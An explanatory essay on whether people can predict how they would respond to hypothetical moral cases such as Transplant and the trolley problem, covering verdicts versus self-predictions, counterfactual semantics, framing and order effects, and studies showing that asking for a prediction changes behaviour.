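# Would you really say that? Predicting one's own response to a hypothetical case

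## What does someone predict when they say "in that case I would say…"?

A hypothetical case is a described situation that a person considers but is not in. Moral philosophers use such cases to test their principles, and psychologists and economists put them to the public in questionnaires. People often answer "in that case I would say…" or "I would do…". These answers look like predictions about the speaker, which may be wrong. Psychologists have compared some of these predictions with behaviour, while philosophers disagree about whether their own use of hypothetical cases depends on such predictions.

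Suppose a reader imagines being a surgeon with five dying patients. Two need a lung, two need a kidney, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type is in for his yearly check-up. His organs would save all five, but he refuses to give them, and taking them would kill him. The reader reports, "I would say no." This answer has at least four meanings, and someone who is right under one of them can be wrong under another.

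### The three standard cases

The surgeon's case is called Transplant. It grew out of a few lines in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), where the British philosopher Philippa Foot asked why we do not feel justified in killing a person for "spare parts", or to make a serum from the body that would save several others. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the dilemma to a surgeon in 1976. The version people now quote, with the check-up and the refusal, comes from her paper *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In it, she also declares that the surgeon's transplants always take. A fact that a writer simply declares to be true in a case is called a stipulation.

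In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track unless someone acts. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Foot's original case, the driver of a tram made the choice. Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection with the same title as Thomson's article, that Thomson replaced the driver with a passenger in 1976 and the passenger with a bystander in 1985. Her reason was that a driver who fails to turn kills the five, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die.

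In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading toward five people, but the bystander now stands on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which would kill him and save the five. This case is also Thomson's; she called it Fat Man, and later writers renamed it. In all three cases, killing the one to save the five is called the consequentialist choice, after the family of theories on which an act's outcome determines whether it is right.

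Most people accept that choice in Switch and reject it in Transplant. Thomson wrote that everybody she had asked thought the driver may turn the trolley, and that everybody thought the surgeon may not operate and the bystander may not push. Later counts show the same tendency with more dissent. The philosopher Howard Nye cites figures John Mikhail published in 2007, in which 90 percent of a varied group called diverting the trolley permissible and 92 percent called the transplant wrong. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed their own profession in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. Of 1,736 respondents on Switch, 63 percent favoured switching and 13 percent opposed it (PhilPapers, *Trolley problem*). Of 1,740 respondents on the bridge case, 22 percent favoured pushing and 56 percent opposed it (PhilPapers, *Footbridge*).

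People disagree about Footbridge more than Thomson's "everybody" suggests. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 website visitors. Averaged over countries, 81 percent chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch and 51 percent did so in Footbridge. In every country, more people chose the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge, though the percentages varied a good deal.

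These numbers come from somewhat different questions. Thomson asked what is permissible, the surveyed philosophers said what one ought to do, and the website's visitors picked an action on a screen. Awad and colleagues use both "acceptable" and "choosing to sacrifice" to describe what they measured.

### Four readings of one sentence

Thomson tells her readers to imagine being the surgeon and then asks whether it would be permissible to operate. The instruction places the reader in the clinic, but the question concerns the act. It is easy to see how a reply could end up halfway between the two. "I would say no" may be short for any of these:

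- "Operating would be wrong."
- "If this happened to me, I would judge that operating was wrong."
- "If this happened to me, I would tell the people around me no."
- "If this happened to me, I would not operate."

"Operating would be wrong" is a verdict, a judgement about the case and not about the speaker. She could pass the same verdict on a surgeon in a novel. The other sentences on the list are self-predictions, which are claims about how the speaker will respond in the future or would respond in circumstances that do not actually hold (a counterfactual response). A self-prediction is true or false depending on how the speaker would in fact respond.

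Thomson's own career illustrates the difference. Kamm (2013) relates in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that Thomson reversed her view in 2008 and denied that a bystander may turn the trolley. She had come to think that a person who would not give up his own life for a good deed may not make somebody else die for it. She withdrew a verdict about the case without learning or predicting anything about her own behavior.

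Both ordinary and philosophical English use "say" for reaching a verdict as well as for speaking. Foot asks why "we should say, without hesitation" that the tram driver should steer towards the one man. Here "say" means judge. She later considers a drug in short supply, where one patient needs the whole stock and five others could each live on a fifth of it. She writes that we "say with regret" that we cannot spare it all for the one, which is much closer to something a doctor would tell a family.

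Suppose the reader is a surgeon, and some years later she faces a case much like the one Thomson described. By then she has treated the five patients for months and knows their children, and the young man strikes her as careless and a little smug. One night she finds herself thinking that it would be right to kill him to save them. Her original verdict against operating could still be correct, but her prediction that she would go on holding it was false.

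She may also predict her judgement correctly but get her words wrong. She is still sure that she must not harm him, but when the heart patient's wife asks whether there is any hope of a donor, she says that the team is looking at every option. She had pictured herself saying a firm "no", but had not pictured saying it to the wife.

What someone says can also differ from what she does. A surgeon might tell the morning meeting that she will have nothing to do with an operation, then be overruled by a senior colleague and prepare the theatre for him that afternoon. Or she might be wrong about everything she would think and say but right that she would not operate, because fear of prison would stop her. A correct prediction of what she would do is therefore weak evidence about the judgement behind it. The judgement is also harder for others to check than her words or conduct, which they can observe.

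Some people notice that they wouldn't do what they judge to be right. When the economist Bryan Caplan posted Thomson's case at Econlib (2013), a reader named Danyzn replied that, with every stipulation in place, operating would be the morally right thing to do. He added that he was certain he would not do it: "My abhorrence of murder is just too strong." These claims are consistent because the first is about the case and the second is about himself. He thought it a mistake to expect a correct moral theory to prescribe only acts that people could bring themselves to carry out.

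Verdicts can also be ambiguous, since a permissible act may or may not be required. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* criticises studies that asked people whether an act was "appropriate", because a yes could mean that the act was required or merely allowed. Thomson had found the same division in conversation: some people told her that the driver must turn the trolley, and others only that he may. If someone thinks that turning it is merely allowed, his verdict doesn't indicate what he would do at the switch, because it fits either choice. "Operating is forbidden" at least suggests what the speaker would do, although Danyzn's case shows that a verdict and the expected act can conflict.

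### Saying as a public act

When a reader answers "I would say no," they are speaking now to whoever posed the case and predicting what they would say later to the people in the clinic.

The first audience already affects what people have reason to say. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorse sacrifice in trolley cases seem less trustworthy, and others are less inclined to choose them as partners. Someone who privately thinks that the surgeon should operate therefore has some reason not to tell a stranger conducting a survey. Finch, another of Caplan's readers, suspected that Thomson's respondents were unanimous either because she had asked an odd set of people or because they wanted to signal their moral status. He offered no evidence, and Thomson's informal polling can't settle the question.

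The audience in the clinic would put different pressures on the surgeon. Grieving relatives are present, a senior colleague may be watching, and the surgeon may fear a lawsuit. Fear and politeness can each make people say things they don't believe, even in smaller matters. A dinner guest smiles at the host's joke despite finding it vile, and a job applicant may answer an offensive question more meekly than she would have imagined (psychologists have staged such an interview to test this). In both examples, the person may privately judge the situation just as they would have predicted but respond differently.

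Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure may change what people think as well as keep them quiet, until certain options become morally "unthinkable". A person's words would then match their private judgement again, but partly because other people had shaped that judgement. So a match does not show that the audience had no influence.

### What asking can collect

A questionnaire can collect a verdict because the person already has one or forms one while answering. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen explains why this requires little else. To judge that a karaoke singer doesn't know the words of a song, a listener must know the right words and hear what the singer sang. In a hypothetical case, the author stipulates facts of that sort, so the person answering only needs to understand the description and be competent at telling right from wrong. Kauppinen accepts that verdicts can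 still go wrong, and cites findings that they shift with the order in which people read the cases. But such shifts are faults in judging the case, which is different from mispredicting one's own response.

A person's imagined response is what they report they would say or do in a hypothetical case. Their actual response is what they say or do when the case, or a staged version they believe is real, happens to them. Checking a self-prediction requires both, but a questionnaire records only the imagined response, however many people answer it and however often they are asked.

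Changing the wording does not solve this problem, although it helps show which reading people have in mind. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes the question "Is it acceptable to…" from "Would you do…" and treats an answer to the latter as a choice of action, but that answer is still a report about a choice the person has not had to make. *Moral judgment reloaded*, a review and test of such dilemmas, lists other variants in which researchers asked whether an act was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and the answers to all of these are verdicts. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked people how likely they would be to sacrifice one person, and separately how many people out of a hundred would find that choice morally acceptable. The second answer is also a prediction, but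 about other people's opinions.

In the discussion under Caplan's post, one reader wrote that in the trolley problem most people "will pull the lever". Another, Bedarz Iliaci, asked how anybody knew that, and whether people show the same preference by their actions. The question was fair, because the surveys he could have consulted had mostly collected verdicts, and saying "will" restates a verdict as a forecast without adding evidence. Actual responses are also hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) notes that an imagined experiment often can't be carried out for ethical, physical or financial reasons. For example, no hospital could carry out Transplant with a real donor.

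People still rely on answers to hypothetical cases, for different purposes. Kamm compares the trolley cases to scientific experiments, because philosophers design them so that rival theories imply different answers, then choose between the theories by judging which answer is correct. This use seems to require verdicts. Survey researchers compare countries and professions, sometimes by respondents' verdicts and sometimes by what respondents say they would do. Economists depend more directly on self-prediction. They ask people what they would pay for something that no shop sells, such as a cleaner lake, and want the answer to match what those people would pay if charged.

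People probably make this kind of prediction most often when judging others. Someone reads about a nurse who kept quiet while a surgeon falsified a patient's chart, thinks "I would have said something", and blames her. He is sitting at home, predicting what he would have said to a superior. The nurse may well have been wrong to keep quiet, and he can think so whatever he would have done himself. But if he blames her because he is sure he would have spoken up, the blame depends on a claim about himself that he has probably never had a chance to check.

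## Is there always a fact about what one would say?

A reader who says "If I were the surgeon, I would say no" is making a counterfactual claim. She can be wrong only if there is a fact about how she would respond. Often there clearly is one. For example, someone who has hated olives for forty years would refuse one tonight. It is less clear that there is such a fact in Transplant, and knowing what philosophers think makes a counterfactual true helps explain why.

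### The closest situation

Around 1970 the American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an account of counterfactuals that is arguably still the most popular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), defenders of the account hold that "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest possible situations in which A holds. A close situation departs from reality only as far as A requires. Someone who says that a glass would have broken if she had dropped it is ignoring situations in which bubble wrap suddenly forms around it.

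Lewis first took closeness to be ordinary overall similarity. In Kit Fine's 1975 counterexample, President Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it, a circuit fails and nothing happens is much more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis therefore ranked the criteria for closeness. The first is to avoid large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid even small breaches. Rough resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

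Suppose a forty-year-old history teacher reads about Transplant and says, "I would say no." On Lewis's ranking, her prediction is true if she says no in the closest situation in which she is a transplant surgeon with these patients. Turning her into a surgeon this afternoon would keep nearly all of history intact, but it would take an enormous breach of natural law, because she would suddenly have to gain the skill and her colleagues would have to gain twenty years of memories. A far smaller change is enough if it comes earlier. At eighteen she ticks a different box on a university application, and events then run their normal course. She goes to medical school, works nights, learns the rules of her profession and gives bad news to several hundred families before the young man comes in for his check-up.

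The surgeon in the hypothetical case lived the same life as the teacher until she was eighteen and a different one after that. The teacher formed many of her opinions after eighteen, and Lewis's ranking gives almost no weight to preserving them. So when the teacher consults her present convictions to predict what she would say as a surgeon, she relies partly on opinions the surgeon may not hold. Her prediction may still be right, since a surgeon has plenty of reasons of her own to refuse.

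Thomson stipulates that the surgeon's transplants always take. No real surgeon has that record, so the stipulation moves us further from the actual world. The closest situation in which a surgeon does have it may be one where medicine has advanced by decades, and perhaps nobody there needs a stranger's lung.

### Which traits stay fixed

The teacher could object that she was asking what she would say with the mind she has now, if the decision somehow fell to her. Ordinary speech allows that reading. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the standard illustration in 1960. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Someone discussing his brutality will say the bomb, and someone discussing his taste in weapons may well say catapults. Neither is mistaken about Caesar, because they are holding different traits fixed.

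Lewis's ranking may not rule this out. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin then lands heads. A friend says, "If you had bet heads, you would have won." That sounds true, but only because the friend holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after you declined. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such examples. If a later fact about a coin can stay fixed, perhaps the teacher's later opinions can too.

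Her prediction depends on which of her own characteristics she keeps when she imagines being the surgeon. If she keeps her principles and gains a surgeon's nerve, she says no. If she also keeps her ignorance of medicine, she probably says that she needs to speak to a doctor. If she keeps her habit of deferring to experts, and a senior colleague favours operating, she may agree with him. Each of these is a reasonable way to understand "if I were the surgeon", and people who answer the question seldom say which they mean.

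Adding detail to the case can also reverse the answer. Lewis used strings of counterfactuals to show this, which philosophers call Sobel sequences after Howard Sobel. The teacher might accept all of the following:

- If I were the surgeon, I would say no.
- If I were the surgeon and one of the five were my son, I would say yes.
- If I were the surgeon, one of the five were my son, and he begged me not to do it, I would say no.

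On the closest-situation account, these predictions are consistent because each added detail takes us to more distant situations. A prediction that is true for the short description may therefore be false for a longer one. This matters when we compare predictions with actual responses, because a real case always has details that the description left out. The teacher's prediction covers those details only if they belong to the closest situation.

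### If I might say yes

Suppose the teacher settles all of this and specifies the traits she is keeping. She thinks about it honestly and concludes that she might say yes and might say no. Lewis took "I might say yes" to mean that "I would say no" is false. By the same rule, "I might say no" means that "I would say yes" is false. Both predictions are therefore false.

The best-known example, again from Quine, concerns two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither change seems smaller than the other. Lewis concluded that the closest situations are tied, with Bizet Italian in some and Verdi French in others. A "would" claim is true only if it holds in all of the closest situations, so neither answer is true.

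Stalnaker disagreed and defended the principle of conditional excluded middle, on which either C would be so if A were, or C would not be so if A were. He explained the composers as a case of vagueness. "Closest" can be made precise in several ways, each of which makes exactly one of the two claims true, but nothing settles which way is right. He also read "might" differently. On his reading, when the teacher says she might say yes, she usually means that for all she knows she would. Her two admissions then describe her ignorance, and one of the predictions could still be true.

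The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains how people's judgments about a fair coin that nobody ever flips give Stalnaker some support. Most people say there is a 50 percent chance that the coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and the same chance that it would have landed tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum, 100 percent, as conditional excluded middle predicts. If Lewis were right and both claims were false, it would be odd to give each an even chance.

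By contrast, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that most everyday counterfactuals are false. For example, quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air in a room will end up outside it. So if Hájek were in his office, he might not breathe normally, and he infers that "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false. Many philosophers resist this conclusion. Karen Lewis, for one, argues that people properly ignore remote possibilities when they say such things. Her reply helps less with the teacher, because the chance that a tired surgeon with a weeping family in front of her would say something she had not foreseen is not remote, and it would be strange to ignore it.

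The teacher can instead say, "If I were the surgeon, there would be a 90 percent chance that I would say no." Neither Lewis nor Stalnaker has any reason to reject this claim, which doesn't require a fact about which answer the teacher would give. Researchers can score such predictions much as meteorologists score forecasts of rain.

The same question comes up in statistics. The Rubin causal model, the usual framework for estimating treatment effects in medicine and economics, assumes that every person has a definite response to each treatment, even those they never receive. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) compares this to a card game. Nature deals each patient a card with "if you took the treatment" on the back and either "cured" or "not cured" on the face, and researchers see the face only if the patient takes the treatment. Assuming that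 every patient has such a card presupposes conditional excluded middle. The statistician Philip Dawid objected to that assumption in 2000, but most of his colleagues kept it. Lin proves that a theory without it can preserve the framework's best-known result, a method for estimating a treatment's effect when people are free to decline it. If that is right for cures, it probably holds for answers to hypothetical cases too, and psychologists could estimate how often people would say yes without assuming that there is a definite answer each person would give.

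### When words give out

So far the teacher has known what "yes" and "no" would mean. Some hypothetical cases are difficult because we have never had to apply our words to anything similar.

In *Other Minds* (1946), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin imagined that someone has made sure a bird is a real goldfinch, neither stuffed nor painted, and that it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thought we wouldn't say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch, but we wouldn't calmly go on calling it one either. He wrote that "we don't know what to say." He was arguing against the view that whoever calls something a goldfinch is predicting how it will behave, so that the future could always prove her wrong. In his view, the future can always make us revise our ideas about goldfinches, but it can't always prove that she was wrong.

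Austin's remark also has the form of a self-prediction, but it is more plausible as a claim about classification. Nothing in our past use of "goldfinch" makes it correct to say of the exploding bird either "it was one" or "it wasn't". Read as a prediction that people would be speechless, the remark is surely false, since people would say a great deal if a goldfinch exploded in front of them. There could therefore be a fact about which words someone would say without there being a fact about which words would be right.

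Quine had a similar doubt about the science-fiction cases that philosophers use to study personal identity, such as a machine making an exact copy of someone. In a 1972 review of a collection on the subject, he questioned whether words have any logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. Nobody has yet needed to decide, for example, which of two such people owes the original person's debts. This doubt applies much less to Transplant, because surgeons, consent and killing are all familiar, and only the guaranteed success of the operations is strange.

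Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) introduced an example in which people do know what to say, but only because of how events happened to turn out. Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) develops it. On an isolated island, the only things that fly are birds. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. Nothing they have said shows whether the word means "bird" or "flying thing".

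If an islander called Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he had first seen it parked on the beach, he would have said just as readily that it was not an ave, and seeing it take off would have taught him that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he would feel that he had always used the word in the same sense, and his neighbours would agree.

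The question of what Edwin would say if he saw an aeroplane has no answer until someone specifies where the aeroplane is, and Edwin has no reason to think its location matters. If he tried to predict his response, he would probably picture one of the two encounters and report what he would say there. His later confidence isn't much help either, because he would be equally confident if he had given the opposite answer. Jackman draws the bolder conclusion that later usage helps to determine what Edwin's word meant all along. The problem for self-prediction doesn't depend on this conclusion, which Jackman concedes many people find hard to accept.

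### Verdicts that shift with the presentation

Moral questionnaires create a situation similar to Edwin's first encounter, because people read one case before another. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order of cases for professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect may be permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong. Others concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and whether luck affects blame. For the trolley cases, about 270 philosophers and 670 other people, all with at least a master's degree, rated each act on a seven-point scale of moral goodness and badness.

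People who first read about pushing a man tended to call that bad and then to rate throwing the switch as similarly bad. People who started with the switch tended to accept it but still condemned the push, and only about half of them gave the two acts the same rating. Order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as those of the other groups, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* reports that several other teams have found that throwing the switch gets lower ratings when it follows a case of pushing.

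Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, reports the same pattern with Transplant from years of asking students. When he presents the trolley first, more than 95 percent say diverting it is permissible, and about 85 percent then say taking the healthy man's organs is not. When he starts with Transplant, an even larger majority rejects the operation, and a much smaller majority accepts diverting the trolley. These are informal classroom figures, and Norcross is a consequentialist who thinks philosophers trust such verdicts too much, but his results are in the same direction as those of the controlled experiments.

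In these studies, people's verdicts on Switch depend a good deal on the order of the cases, while most people reject Transplant in either order. So a student who predicts "I would say that operating is wrong" is probably right whichever case comes first. To predict what she would say about the trolley, she needs to know what she will have read beforehand.

Norcross also tested how removing options affects people's answers, using a case by the philosopher Peter Unger. A trolley is heading toward six people. A bystander can do nothing, divert it onto a track with three people, or send a second trolley carrying two people into its path. The fourth option is to use a remote control to steer a large man on motorised roller skates into the trolley's path, which kills only him. Norcross sent a random half of each class out of the room and gave the rest all four options. Between 75 and 85 percent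 said using the man was permissible. He then brought in the other half and gave them only two options, doing nothing or using the man. In every class but one, between 65 and 75 percent said using him was wrong. In the remaining class, a slight majority said it was permissible.

If the halves were alike, as random selection makes likely, at least 40 percent of the students in most classes would have answered differently in the other half of the room. Yet when Norcross asked whether the two middle options made a moral difference, everyone in both halves said no. This was a judgment about what matters morally, but it is natural to infer from it that one's own answer would stay the same. Many of the students who drew that inference would have been wrong about themselves. Nobody can tell which ones, because each student answered only one version first.

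Even the choice between "you" and a name affects people's answers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a case by Bernard Williams in which a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if the visitor kills one of them himself. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. They asked whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot. They also put the same kind of question about Switch to philosophers, asking whether throwing the switch was permissible, and compared the answers with those that Nadelhoffer and Feltz had collected from undergraduates in 2008.

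| Question | Group | Yes, for "you" | Yes, for someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Obligated to shoot one villager? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| Permissible to throw the switch? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Only 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers answered the question about the villagers, and 49 philosophers answered the one about the switch, so a few people could noticeably change these percentages. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with everyone giving a plain verdict. If an act is obligatory for Jim, it should be obligatory for anyone in his position. Self-predictions don't have to match in this way, since a reader may well expect Jim to behave differently from herself. Perhaps "you" led the undergraduates to picture themselves holding the gun, and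 their doubts about whether they could fire it affected their answers about whether they ought to. That doesn't explain why the philosophers' answers shifted the other way. Tobia and colleagues consider whether philosophers might credit themselves with better motives than Jim's, but they know of no direct evidence for it.

There may still be a definite fact about what a person would say for each order, set of options and wording. But someone who announces what she would say about "the trolley case" has usually specified none of these, and she probably doesn't think she needs to. In later experiments, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants reflect before answering. They also asked participants whether they knew the issues well and had held a stable opinion about them before the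 study. Reflection did not shrink the effects, and people who reported a stable opinion were just as susceptible as everyone else. Presumably most of them would have predicted that the order of the questions would not affect their answers.

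## How could such a prediction be checked?

Suppose a customer says she would return the extra money if a cashier gave her twenty pounds too much in change. Her prediction is far easier to test than one about Transplant, because a researcher can ask the shop to make the mistake and then watch what she does. But he can't compare her prediction with her behaviour while keeping everything else the same. If he asks her first, she goes into the shop having told someone that she is honest. If the cashier makes the mistake first, she already knows what she did when he asks.

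Asking people what they would do costs much less than staging the situation, and it requires no deception. In the 1960s some psychologists therefore recommended replacing deceptive experiments with such questions. Critics objected that intending to do something is different from doing it. One way to answer them is to show that the same people later do what they said. In *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (2007), a Japanese paper on how asking about an intention affects behaviour, the sociologist Yamaguchi argues that such a match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question itself may have produced it.

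### Who imagines and who experiences

A researcher can avoid this problem by asking some people and testing others. He asks a randomly chosen half of the shop's customers what they would do if they were given too much change, and the cashier gives too much change to the other half. If 90 percent of those he asks say they would return the money, and only 60 percent of those who receive it do, then customers as a group overestimate how often they would return it. The random choice makes the two halves alike on average, and his question can't affect anyone's behaviour at the till. But he has only one response from each person, so he can't tell which customers were wrong about themselves, or whether those who say they would return the money are more likely to do so than those who say they would keep it.

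He also has to make sure that both halves face the same case. He tells people in his question that the cashier has made a mistake, but in the shop some customers will pocket the change without counting it. He will count them as dishonest, although they never faced the choice the others imagined.

To learn about individuals, he needs both the prediction and the actual response from the same people. He can ask everyone first, stage the mistake later, and compare each customer's prediction with her behaviour. However, being asked may change how she behaves. He can try to prevent this by waiting a few weeks and hiding any connection between his question and the shop, but to find out whether that worked, he needs to compare these customers with a group he never asked. He will also lose the people who don't come back.

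If he stages the mistake first and asks afterwards, the question can't affect what she does. But if she kept the money, she may simply remember that when she answers, or say whatever makes it look reasonable. Asking what she would have predicted beforehand doesn't help much. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, a study of hindsight, people remembered or reconstructed how probable they had thought certain events were. Judging by those figures, they seldom saw themselves as having been very surprised by what happened. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite other research in which people failed to estimate what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when explicitly told to overcome the bias. Still, asking afterwards can be informative when the answer contradicts the behaviour.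 If the customer kept the money last week and sincerely says today that she would return it, her mistaken prediction can't be due to inexperience.

A prediction can sometimes be checked against an event that will happen anyway. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, used the 1984 American presidential election. On the evening before it, callers telephoned students at Ohio State University who said they had registered to vote on campus. The callers drew slips to decide which students to ask whether they expected to vote. They asked 32, who all said yes, and ended the call with another 28 without asking. The researchers later checked the official voter rolls and found that at most 18 of the 28 unasked students (64 percent) had voted. Students like these were clearly too optimistic about their own turnout.

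An election is a real choice, and official records show who voted. But researchers can't control what a natural event involves or who experiences it, and few such events happen on a date known in advance. If a survey asked thousands of people whether they would go back into a burning house for a neighbour, the researchers might have to wait years for enough fires. The people who experienced one could also differ from everyone else, perhaps because they lived in older houses.

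### Predictions that come true because someone asked

Of the 32 Ohio students who predicted that they would vote, between 81 and 88 percent did, compared with 57 to 64 percent of the other 28 (the ranges reflect a few students who claimed to have voted elsewhere). Asking for a prediction therefore seems to have led some students to vote. With only 60 students, the difference barely reached statistical significance, and a similar study of registering to vote found a smaller difference that was not significant.

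Greenwald and colleagues were building on work by the American psychologist Steven Sherman, who published three experiments in 1980. In each, he asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request. Later, someone made the request both to them and to people who had made no prediction.

Yamaguchi describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, interviewers visited female students in their residences and asked 17 of them whether they would write an essay in favour of banning visits from the opposite sex, whatever their own opinion. Another 21 heard only that such a request might come. Two weeks later, a different interviewer made the request and pretended to have no connection with the earlier visit, so that students would feel no need to look consistent to the same person. In the charity experiment, callers picked people at random from a city's telephone directory and asked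 46 of them whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Three days later, they asked for this help in earnest, and also called 46 people who had heard nothing about it. The remaining experiment was about singing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, list the results of all three:

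| Request | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting | Agreed without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | 29% | 33% | 67% |
| Sing over the telephone | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Collect for charity | 48% | 31% | 4% |

We can see how wrong the predictions were by comparing them with the behavior of people who had predicted nothing. People expected to be far more charitable than they would have been without predicting, and much less willing to write the essay or sing. But when we compare the predictions with what the same people later did, the errors about the essay and the singing almost disappear, and the error about the charity shrinks from 44 percentage points to 17. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

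Yamaguchi compares each student's prediction with what that student did. The interviewers were able to make the essay request to 15 of the 17 students who had made a prediction. All four who had said they would agree did so, and ten of the eleven who had said they would refuse did so. With 14 of 15 predictions correct, asking people what they would do looks almost as good as observing them. But two thirds of the students who had made no prediction agreed to write the essay. If the 15 would have behaved like them without making a prediction, about ten would have agreed. Only four had predicted that, so at least six predictions would have been wrong.

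Yamaguchi makes this argument with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation among the 15 students was 0.85, but without the effect of asking it could have been at most 0.46. The charity experiment allows a similar calculation. Of the 22 people who had predicted they would help, 13 agreed to, as did one of the 23 who had predicted they would not. Together that is 31 percent, compared with 4 percent of the people who had made no prediction. The groups are small and the exact figures uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

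Later researchers found the effect in some settings and not in others. One of the 11 studies that Spangenberg and Greenwald collected concerned a close Senate race in 1986. Everyone who made a prediction said they would vote, and 86 percent did. Turnout was already 87 percent among those who made no prediction, which left little room for a prediction to raise it. University alumni were equally likely to pledge a donation whether or not someone had first asked them to predict if they would. But when students predicted whether they would resist cheating on a take-home quiz, 51 percent resisted, compared with 29 percent of those who made no prediction.

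Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. On average, asking people about a behaviour raised it by 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. If half of people do something without being asked, these effects correspond to roughly 60 and 56 percent doing it after a question. So Sherman's results were unusually large. The effect was stronger in laboratories than in the field, weakened as time passed, and disappeared for risky or undesirable behaviour. In a commentary on this paper, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that their own review reached a different conclusion, and they think the case for using such questions in public health is limited.

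It isn't clear why asking changes what people do. Sherman suggested that people imagine the action when they make a prediction, then recall that scene when they get the chance to act. Other psychologists think the question brings an existing attitude to mind. A third explanation is that the question reminds people of the gap between what they approve of and what they usually do, and they act to relieve the discomfort. Wood and colleagues rated the studies for features that should matter under each explanation, and found little support for any of them. These tests were indirect, though, because few of the original researchers had measured the supposed causes.

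An anonymous form may not prevent the effect either. Wood and colleagues found nearly the same average effect with personal contact (0.22) as without it (0.24). Yamaguchi, however, suspects that the effect occurs mainly in one-to-one interviews. When he asked students whether they would attend the next week's class, answering in an interview brought their attendance closer to their predictions, but answering a written questionnaire did not.

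### What the totals leave open

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would press a certain button, and 66 say yes. Later all 100 get the chance, and 84 press it. (A well-known experiment with mice produced similar percentages.) The two rates differ by 18 percentage points, but these totals don't show how many of the 100 people predicted their own behaviour correctly.

A prediction matches if the person said yes and pressed, or said no and did not press. Let *a* be the number who said yes and pressed. Then 66 − *a* people said yes but did not press, and 84 − *a* said no but pressed. That leaves *a* − 50 people who said no and did not press. The number of matches is therefore *a* + (*a* − 50), or 2*a* − 50. No group can have fewer than zero members, so *a* ranges from 50 to 66, and the number of matches ranges from 50 to 82.

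If people's answers were unrelated to their behaviour, 84 percent of the 66 who said yes would press, or about 55.4 people. Of the 34 who said no, 16 percent would not press, or about 5.4 people. In total, about 61 people's answers would match their behaviour.

| | Fewest matches | Answers unrelated to behaviour | Most matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, pressed | 50 | 55.4 | 66 |
| Said yes, did not press | 16 | 10.6 | 0 |
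| Said no, pressed | 34 | 28.6 | 18 |
| Said no, did not press | 0 | 5.4 | 16 |
| **Matches** | **50** | **60.9** | **82** |

So if 61 of the 100 people predict themselves correctly, that is no evidence of self-knowledge. Even 82 correct predictions is fewer than the 84 someone would get by ignoring the answers and predicting that everybody would press. To measure individual-level prediction, researchers have to check whether people who say yes press more often than people who say no. With the most matches possible, all 66 people who said yes press, compared with 18 of the 34 who said no. With the fewest, all 34 who said no press, so people who said no press more often than people who said yes.

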